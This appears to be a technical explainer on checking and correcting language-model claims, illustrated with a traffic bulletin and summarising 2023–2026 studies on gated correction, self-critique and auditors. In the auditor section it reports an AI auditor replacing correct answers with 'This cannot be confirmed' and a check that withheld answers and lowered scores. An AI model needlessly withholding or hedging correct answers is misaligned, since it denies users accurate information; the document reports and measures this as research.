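Suppose the stuck detector on the ring road shows 20 km/h, while phones in passing vehicles show an average of 88 km/h. A Kalman filter would combine the two readings in a weighted average, giving more weight to the more precise source. With standard deviations of 4 km/h for the detector and 10 km/h for the phones, the result is 29 km/h, far from the true speed of 90 km/h. This method assumes that both sources are working and that their errors are of the usual size. The gap of 68 km/h is more than six times the standard deviation expected for the difference between the readings, so one of the sources is probably faulty. An operator should test for this before averaging.

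For a yes/no question such as whether there is a jam, the operator can use each source's error rates instead. *Beyond Line of Sight* (Antonopoulos, Bolovinou and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to connected vehicles that share what they see. The system divides the area into a grid and gives each cell a 50% starting probability of containing an object. Each vehicle's report then raises or lowers that probability according to how often that vehicle misses objects or reports ones that aren't there. If a vehicle cannot see a cell, its report leaves that cell's probability unchanged.

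For a jam, each report multiplies the odds by a ratio:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{jam})}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{no jam})}$$

Suppose every source reports a jam 90% of the time when there is one and 10% of the time when there isn't. A report of a jam then multiplies the odds of a jam by nine, and a report of free-flowing traffic divides them by nine. If a detector shows a jam and two map services show none, the probability of a jam falls from 50% to 10%.

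The calculation assumes that the sources' errors are independent. If both map services buy the same vehicle positions, as two of the five companies in the Atlanta study did, they should count as one source. The detector and the map data then cancel out, and the probability stays at 50%. Counting Weckert's 99 phones as separate sources would multiply the odds of a jam by nine for each phone, and data from a passing car could not outweigh that.

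A majority vote is simpler because it needs no error rates. If three independent sources are each wrong 10% of the time, at least two are wrong at once 2.8% of the time. If all three use the same feed, the vote is wrong as often as the feed, 10% of the time. Antonopoulos and colleagues likewise treat a vehicle that disagrees with several others as less reliable than one that disagrees with just one.

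A vote also assumes that all the sources observe the same place at the same time. When a queue has just reached a detector near junction 5, a camera at junction 4 and phones further back will show free-flowing traffic. A majority vote would then reject the only source that had detected the jam.

The remaining option is "cannot tell". Antonopoulos and colleagues mark a cell as uncertain if its probability of being occupied is neither high nor low, either because no vehicle could see it or because the vehicles disagreed. In tests that combined a simulator with a real vehicle, pooling reports from six vehicles instead of using one raised the share of occupied cells the system recognised from 82% to 94%. These figures do not measure how often the method settled disagreements correctly.

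A traffic operator needs to know why a forecast is uncertain. If there is no data, any working source would help, but if two sources conflict, the operator needs a third that shares no equipment or data with either. Leaving a forecast undecided also requires that someone can wait or look further. On the ring road, a forecast with a 50% chance of a jam could stay undecided until a camera image arrives, but drivers approaching junction 4 have to choose a route before then.

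## Correcting flagged errors and the measured effect on accuracy

A flag marks a claim as probably wrong but does not always supply the right answer. Suppose a checker flags the ring-road bulletin's claim that northbound traffic is moving at 38 km/h, because reliable detectors recorded 92 km/h. The traffic service can replace the figure with the detector reading, ask the model to try again, withhold the claim or pass it to a person. These options differ in how many errors they remove and how much information they leave drivers with.

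### Four responses to a flag

Replacing the figure works when a reliable reference value exists. A program can write 92 km/h into the bulletin, or the model can revise the text after receiving the reading. The correction must also cover words that depended on the old figure, such as "down to" and "because a lane is closed".

If the model retries without seeing the sensor reading, it may fix a slip such as a wrong unit, but it has no new information about the road. Withholding a flagged claim removes it whether it was right or wrong. A person can use evidence the checker lacked, such as a camera image, but needs time to look at it.

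The table compares the responses for a hypothetical system that makes 10,000 claims, 500 of them wrong. The checker flags 300 of the wrong claims and 190 of the correct ones. Inserting the reference value corrects 90% of the flagged wrong claims, and trying again corrects 20%. Each of these two responses also makes 30% of the flagged correct claims wrong. The table assumes that the person handles every flagged claim correctly.

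| Response | Claims published | Wrong claims published | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 10,000 | 500 | 5.0% |
| Insert the reference value | 10,000 | 287 | 2.9% |
| Try again | 10,000 | 497 | 5.0% |
| Withhold | 9,510 | 200 | 2.1% |
| Pass to a person | 10,000 | 200 | 2.0% |

None of the ways of handling flagged claims fixes the 200 wrong claims that the checker missed. Withholding flagged claims gives nearly the same error rate as having a person review them, but it removes 190 correct claims, one of which could be about a real road closure. If every withheld claim counts as a failure, withholding produces 690 failures, compared with 500 with no check.

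Human review is hard to provide for so many claims. At these rates, a system that tests 12,000 claims an hour would flag 588 of them, and reviewing each flag for thirty seconds would keep five people busy. An operator would probably reserve human review for claims that could divert many drivers, such as road closures.

The service has fewer options with a forecast, because it has no reference value for the bulletin's prediction of 25 km/h until 17:15. Before then, it can correct the present speed and rerun the forecaster, label the forecast as uncertain, or withhold it.

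### A controlled comparison in chemistry

Nobody appears to have compared these responses on traffic claims. The closest controlled comparison of self-checks and external checks is about chemistry and materials science. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) gave 528 prompts to Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B. The prompts asked for facts such as a drug's molecular formula or a material's formation energy, which is the energy change when it forms from its elements. Each model answered under five conditions, three times each:

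- **Baseline:** the model answers without any check.
- **Self-critique:** the model reviews and revises its answer without tools.
- **Retrieval:** the prompt already contains the correct facts from a database.
- **Gated correction:** a program checks the answer against databases. If a claim fails, the program gives the model the reference value and asks for a corrected answer.
- **Best of eight:** the model answers eight times, and the system selects one answer.

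The researchers also ran CoVe without tools, as a more demanding self-check.

In gated correction, the program looks for pairs of names and values, such as ampicillin and its formula. A formula must match the database exactly. A formation energy passes if it is within 0.15 electronvolts per atom or 25% of the reference value. The table gives the error rate among committed answers, meaning those that contained a value the program could read.

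| Method | Wrong molecular formulas | Wrong formation energies |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 22% | 31% |
| Self-critique | about 22% | 38% |
| CoVe | 19% | 29.5% |
| Gated correction | 4% | 24% |

Self-critique corrected 35 formation energies but made 55 correct ones wrong. CoVe's figure was 29.5%, against an exact baseline of 31.3%, which the researchers count as no improvement. They also call its result on formulas essentially unchanged, although the error rate fell from 21.7% to 18.8%. That could be a small real gain, but they report no test of whether chance could explain it.

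About a quarter of CoVe's formation-energy answers used a typographic minus sign that the grading program misread, so Polat and colleagues recalculated the CoVe result to allow for it. They did not recalculate the self-critique result, so misread minus signs may account for some of the harm that self-critique appeared to cause.

The retrieval results depend heavily on how missing answers are counted. With retrieval, models had the correct formula in the prompt but often replied in ordinary prose, and the program found no usable formula in 42% of their answers, compared with 22% for both gated correction and the baseline. If missing answers count as failures, retrieval failed 43% of the time and gated correction 25%. However, 65% of the retrieval answers that the program treated as missing did contain the right formula, in wording that a chemist would have understood but the program could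 not link to the compound.

When the prompt required the model to restate the retrieved value as its final answer, 1% of formation-energy answers failed, compared with 33% for gated correction. If a reference value is available for every claim, giving it to the model at the start and requiring the model to repeat it can work better than checking the answer afterwards. Gated correction needed 3.2 times fewer lookups for formulas, but a traffic service that already holds its detector readings would gain little from avoiding lookups. It could put the current speeds in the bulletin and check only the claims that have no reading to copy.

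Best of eight did slightly better than gated correction on formation energy, with 21% of committed answers wrong instead of 24%. The right value was often among the eight attempts, but extra attempts did not produce it for a formula the model had never learned. Best of eight took eight model calls per prompt, compared with an average of 1.75 for gated correction and four for CoVe.

### Which errors the databases fixed

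Nearly all the improvement on formulas came from the two open models.

| Model | Wrong formulas, no check | Wrong formulas, gated correction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 0% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 20% | 2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 46% | 1% |

The two closed models made few errors before correction, and the changes in their accuracy were too small to distinguish from chance. Errors were concentrated in rare compounds, and the error rate across all four models rose from 0% for well-known compounds to 58% for the most recently recorded ones. Databases can also help the closed models where they make more mistakes. For the half-lives of 63 isotopes, gated correction raised the four models' combined accuracy from 81% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 88% to 99% and GPT-5.5 from 82% to 93%, but these two gains were not statistically significant after correcting for the number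 of tests.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, gave wrong formulas half the time, and gated correction made no difference because the checker caught almost none of the errors. The model wrote the numbers in formulas as subscript characters, which the extraction program could not read. A traffic checker that looks for "38 km/h" could likewise miss "thirty-eight kilometres an hour". A forecast with named fields, such as FedLLM's JSON records, avoids this problem.

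Formatting can also make correction look more effective than it is. In a test on physical constants, gated correction at first seemed to raise accuracy from 84% to 99%. The researchers then checked each error and found that about 23 of the 29 were correct values in scientific notation. The program that read the answers had dropped the exponents, and correction had only restated the values in a form it could read. With a better program, accuracy was 95.0% before correction and 95.7% after.

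Other flags were false because the model and the database used different definitions. A band gap is the energy an electron needs to move freely in a material. The database held calculated band gaps, which run one to two electronvolts below measured ones. Of 116 band-gap answers that a simple check flagged, 107 were correct experimental values. After Polat and colleagues accepted either calculated or measured values, the error rate fell from 34.6% to 0%. Similarly, checking against a detector's time-mean speed can flag a correct claim about speed over a whole segment. Replacing a correct answer with the reference value in such cases would introduce an error.

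This happened with the Sackur–Tetrode constant, a physical constant whose value depends on a standard pressure. The reference list used an older pressure convention, so the check rejected answers that followed the modern one. Across all the constants, gated correction spoiled five answers from the closed models before the researchers updated the reference value, and none afterward.

### An equation for the net effect

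Polat and colleagues combine these effects in one equation:

$$e_1 = e_0(1 - r_d r_p) + (1 - e_0)\varphi\rho$$

- **e₀** is the share of claims that are wrong before checking, and **e₁** the share that are wrong afterwards.
- **r_d** is detection recall, the share of wrong claims that the checker flags.
- **r_p** is the repair rate, the share of flagged wrong claims that are correct after revision.
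- **φ** is the false-flag rate, the share of correct claims that the checker flags.
- **ρ** is the break rate, the share of those falsely flagged claims that revision makes wrong.

A claim that is initially wrong becomes correct only if the checker flags it and the revision succeeds. This happens with probability r_d × r_p, so a share of 1 − r_d r_p of the wrong claims remains wrong. A claim that is initially correct becomes wrong if a false flag leads to a bad revision, which happens with probability φ × ρ. Weighting these two outcomes by the initial shares of wrong and correct claims and adding them gives e₁. The equation assumes that every claim is still there after revision, so it does not cover withholding.

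For molecular formulas, e₀ was 0.22, r_d was 0.82 and r_p was 0.97. If revision breaks almost nothing, the second term is close to zero:

$$e_1 \approx 0.22 \times (1 - 0.82 \times 0.97) \approx 0.045$$

The predicted error rate of 4.5% is close to the measured 4%. This comparison checks whether the rates are consistent with each other, because the equation has to hold if they all come from the same claims. Gated correction fixed 86 formulas and broke 6, counting each pair of prompt and model once.

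Detection mattered more than repair. Once the program flagged an error and supplied the reference value, the model corrected it 80% to 97% of the time, whatever the type of fact. Detection varied far more. The program flagged 82% of wrong formulas but only 19% of wrong formation energies. With 19% detection, even perfect repair would lower the formation-energy error rate only from 31% to about 25%, close to the 24% that the researchers measured. With 82% detection, a repair rate of 80% would have lowered it to about 11%. In the extreme case, Qwen3-235B got 59% of formation energies wrong and the program flagged none of the 57 errors it could have caught, so correction did not help.

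The researchers added a second detector that flagged a formation energy when the model's repeated answers disagreed. Detection rose from 19% to at least 94%, but accuracy did not improve. Answers often varied even when the original was right, so the detector also flagged 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's correct formation energies. It provided no reference value, so the model could only try again, and only 46% of the regenerated answers were correct.

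Models can fail to fix an error even when it is flagged correctly. The high repair rates in chemistry come from fairly strong models that only had to copy a value. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, tested harder revisions, such as bringing a text to an exact word count while keeping certain phrases. After each draft, a program reported every remaining fault, and the model could revise up to eight times. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, but twelve smaller models averaged 39.3%. In failed attempts, the model often repeated an earlier draft word for word.

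*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports similar trouble with a simpler task, in which a tool flagged dead web links in models' answers. In GPT-5.1's final answers, 0.6% of the links were still dead. The share was 7.5% for the smaller GPT-5-nano because it kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected, in some cases through 14 rounds. Ordinary code could have deleted those links, just as it can overwrite a wrong speed in a bulletin.

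**The equation with traffic figures.** Suppose 5% of a traffic system's claims are wrong. The checker flags 60% of them, and revision corrects 90% of those. It also flags 10% of the correct claims, and revision spoils 30% of those. These are invented rates:

$$e_1 = 0.05 \times (1 - 0.6 \times 0.9) + 0.95 \times 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.023 + 0.0285 = 0.0515$$

Checking slightly lowers accuracy in this case. Out of 10,000 claims, the system corrects 270 wrong ones but makes 285 correct ones wrong, because correct claims outnumber wrong ones nineteen to one. Lowering the false-flag rate to 2% cuts the newly introduced errors to 57 and the overall error rate to about 2.9%. With the other rates unchanged, checking improves accuracy only if the false-flag rate is below about 9.5%.

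The break rate depends on what caused the false flag. Replacing a claim of 88 km/h with an accurate reading of 92 km/h does no harm. But if a faulty detector caused the flag, the inserted reading is wrong, so nearly every such revision makes a correct claim wrong. With a 2% false-flag rate and a 100% break rate, the final error would be 4.2%, and most of the benefit would be lost.

Automatic correction also has less room to improve accuracy when the model is already accurate. If only 1% of claims were wrong, the checker with the 2% false-flag rate and 30% break rate would raise that to about 1.05%. An operator who switches to a better forecaster should therefore test whether automatic correction still helps.

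### Correct facts and wrong final answers

Correcting a fact does not always correct the answer that depends on it. Polat and colleagues set 52 tasks in which models first needed a chemical fact and then had to use it, such as by calculating a compound's molar mass from its formula. The models answered 83% correctly without checks and 80% with gated correction of the facts, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

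In an audit of 205 flags, 203 concerned facts that did not affect the answer. Correction fixed only 28% of the errors that did affect it, because the program did not check the arithmetic. It also made 8% of the correct answers wrong.

The researchers then added a check on the final quantity. A program calculated the molar mass from the verified formula and gave the model the result if its answer differed. Accuracy rose to 90%, as 19 wrong answers were corrected and 5 correct answers became wrong. Most of the gain came from Qwen3-235B, which rose from 73% to 100%, while DeepSeek v4 Pro fell from 96% to 92%.

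A traffic bulletin can fail in the same way. The 2 km between junctions 4 and 5 take just over three minutes at 38 km/h, but less than a minute and a half at 92 km/h. If a checker corrects the speed from 38 to 92 km/h but leaves the travel time at three minutes, the part drivers are most likely to use is still wrong. The forecast of 25 km/h at 17:15 also needs correcting if the model based it on the wrong present speed. Code can easily recalculate the travel time, but the forecaster has to rerun the forecast.

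### Unaided self-correction since 2023

The failure of self-critique in the chemistry test is consistent with an older result. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to review and revise their answers without outside information. In another version, they used the true answers to stop the process as soon as the model was right.

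| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Stopped when right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Earlier studies had reported gains like those in the last column. In the equation, using the true answers sets detection recall to 1 and the false-flag rate to 0, so revision can only help. But anyone with the true answers would not need the model, and without them the models could not reliably tell which answers to change. The wording of the request also affected accuracy. On school mathematics, Llama 2 fell from 62.0% to 58.0% after a plain request to verify the answer, and to 43.5% after one request to report serious problems.

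These models are now old, and newer reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, often re-examining a solution along the way. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested eight such models on five sets of mathematics problems and tracked whether each model's first complete answer changed later in its working. More than 90% of the later re-examinations kept the same answer, and mostly fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. All the work after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the text and added 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. This partly supports the 2023 finding, since the models rarely corrected themselves, but their accuracy rose slightly instead of falling.

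*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that unaided revision can help. Its clearest case is SAT, a logic puzzle in which the model must set each variable to true or false so that a formula holds. A solution is hard to find but can be checked by substituting the values into the formula. One unaided revision raised the accuracy of Claude Haiku 4.5 from 75.6% to 93.6% and that of Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. On a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, by contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of its answers and changed 13.25% from right to wrong. The study did not compare revision with using the same amount of computing for several independent attempts, so part of the gain may come from having a second try.

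Traffic claims resemble SAT only when the model can test them by arithmetic, as with inconsistent figures for flow, speed and density.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, found mixed results across 29 open models, including some reasoning models. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes/no reading questions, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. Llama 3.1 8B improved the most on mathematics, from 17.4% to 43.0%. It usually scores far above 17.4% on these problems, so revision may have repaired incomplete or badly formatted answers.

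Zhang calculates the change in accuracy as in the equation above, but uses a single recovery rate in place of r_d r_p and a single harm rate in place of φρ. On mathematics, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B corrected 48.1% of its wrong answers and made 4.2% of its right answers wrong, which raised its accuracy by 6.5 points from about 80%. At the same rates, a model that was already right more than 92% of the time would lose accuracy. Phi-4-reasoning-plus started at 92.5%, corrected 27 wrong answers and made 31 right answers wrong.

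*SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen more recent models. Each chose among four designs for a computer system, using a simulator with a deliberate flaw that changed which design was best in some cases but not in others. The researchers then asked each model to review its choice. The review helped the strongest models return to sound choices that they had wrongly abandoned, but it introduced new errors in several other models. The models had some help during the review, because they could open files they had skipped the first time. A traffic checker faces a similar task when a detector is slightly off, judging whether a known flaw matters. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol did nearly as well with the flawed simulator as with a sound one.

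The 2023 finding no longer holds as a general rule. Newer models can improve their answers by revising them without outside help, especially when an answer is easy to test. But this kind of revision still makes some correct answers wrong, and it helps less as the first answers improve.

Part of the difficulty may be that the model sees the draft as its own. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models often miss errors in their own output but correct the same errors when they appear as someone else's. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) gives an average rate of 64.5% for this blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning training, and proposes reviewing a draft in a fresh session so that the model treats it as outside text. The 2023 CoVe prompts similarly introduced the model's own answers as coming "from another source".

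### Auditors with access to the records

A reviewer that is given evidence can still spoil good answers. In *Vestrum*, Parashar, Douglass and colleagues (2026) describe a system that tries out changes to the software around a language model and keeps those that help. In one test, which asks questions about long records of an agent's work, the system tried adding an auditor, a further language model call that compared each finished answer with the raw records. The auditor rewrote 82 of 120 answers. It corrected 5 wrong answers and made 9 correct answers wrong.

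A more cautious auditor checked only questions about counts and states, and was told to keep the draft unless the records contradicted it. It changed 12 answers, correcting 6 and making 4 wrong. The net gain of two could easily be chance, but the caution clearly reduced needless rewriting. In a separate test on long conversations, an auditor changed 22 answers, improving 2 and making 6 worse. Three of those 6 had been correct, and the auditor replaced them with statements such as "This cannot be confirmed".

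The system did better when it checked information earlier. The agent kept notes as it read the records, and a check compared each note with its source before the agent could use it in later answers. The check corrected 17 of the 18 notes it examined. For a traffic service, this would mean checking the detector readings and closure entries before the model writes the bulletin.

Parashar and colleagues also measured the effect of checks that hold back answers. In a game where an agent has to work out hidden rules, one check blocked a rule until the agent had enough varied evidence. It held back an answer in every trial run, and the average score fell from 36.7 to 26.7. Another check tested each proposed rule against the logged observations and could hold back an answer up to three times. The system kept this second check, and switching it off in the final test lowered the score from 70.8 to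 64.1. Withholding helped when the agent could use the delay to find a better answer. A traffic service could hold a doubtful road closure report until the next camera image arrives, with a time limit after which it publishes the report as uncertain or passes it to a person.

### Why CoVe helped in 2023 but not in chemistry

CoVe improved the accuracy of lists and biographies in 2023 tests but made almost no difference to chemical facts in 2026 tests. Both results can hold because the tasks differ. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a 2024 survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, concludes that prompting alone had worked for self-correction only in tasks unusually suited to it. The survey gives CoVe's lists as an example, since the model can check each name with a separate, easier question.

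A question about one compound's formula does not break down in this way. The obvious verification question, "What is the formula of sotorasib?", repeats the original, so it doesn't help a model that never learned the formula.

CoVe raised its list scores largely by deleting doubtful names. When the answer is a single formula, deleting it leaves no answer, so the model has to find the right value, which is harder than recognising a doubtful entry.

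Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) could remove a nonexistent junction from a traffic bulletin, much as it removes a wrong name from a list. But the current speed, like a rare formula, can only come from outside data.

A self-check may still help decide which answers to look up. On rare compounds, models usually gave different wrong formulas each time, and disagreement among eight answers flagged 86% of the errors. Many flagged answers were correct, so asking the model to revise all of them could introduce new errors. Looking up each flagged compound in a database would take little effort and supply the correct formula. Polat and colleagues suggest combining self-checks with lookups but did not test the combination.
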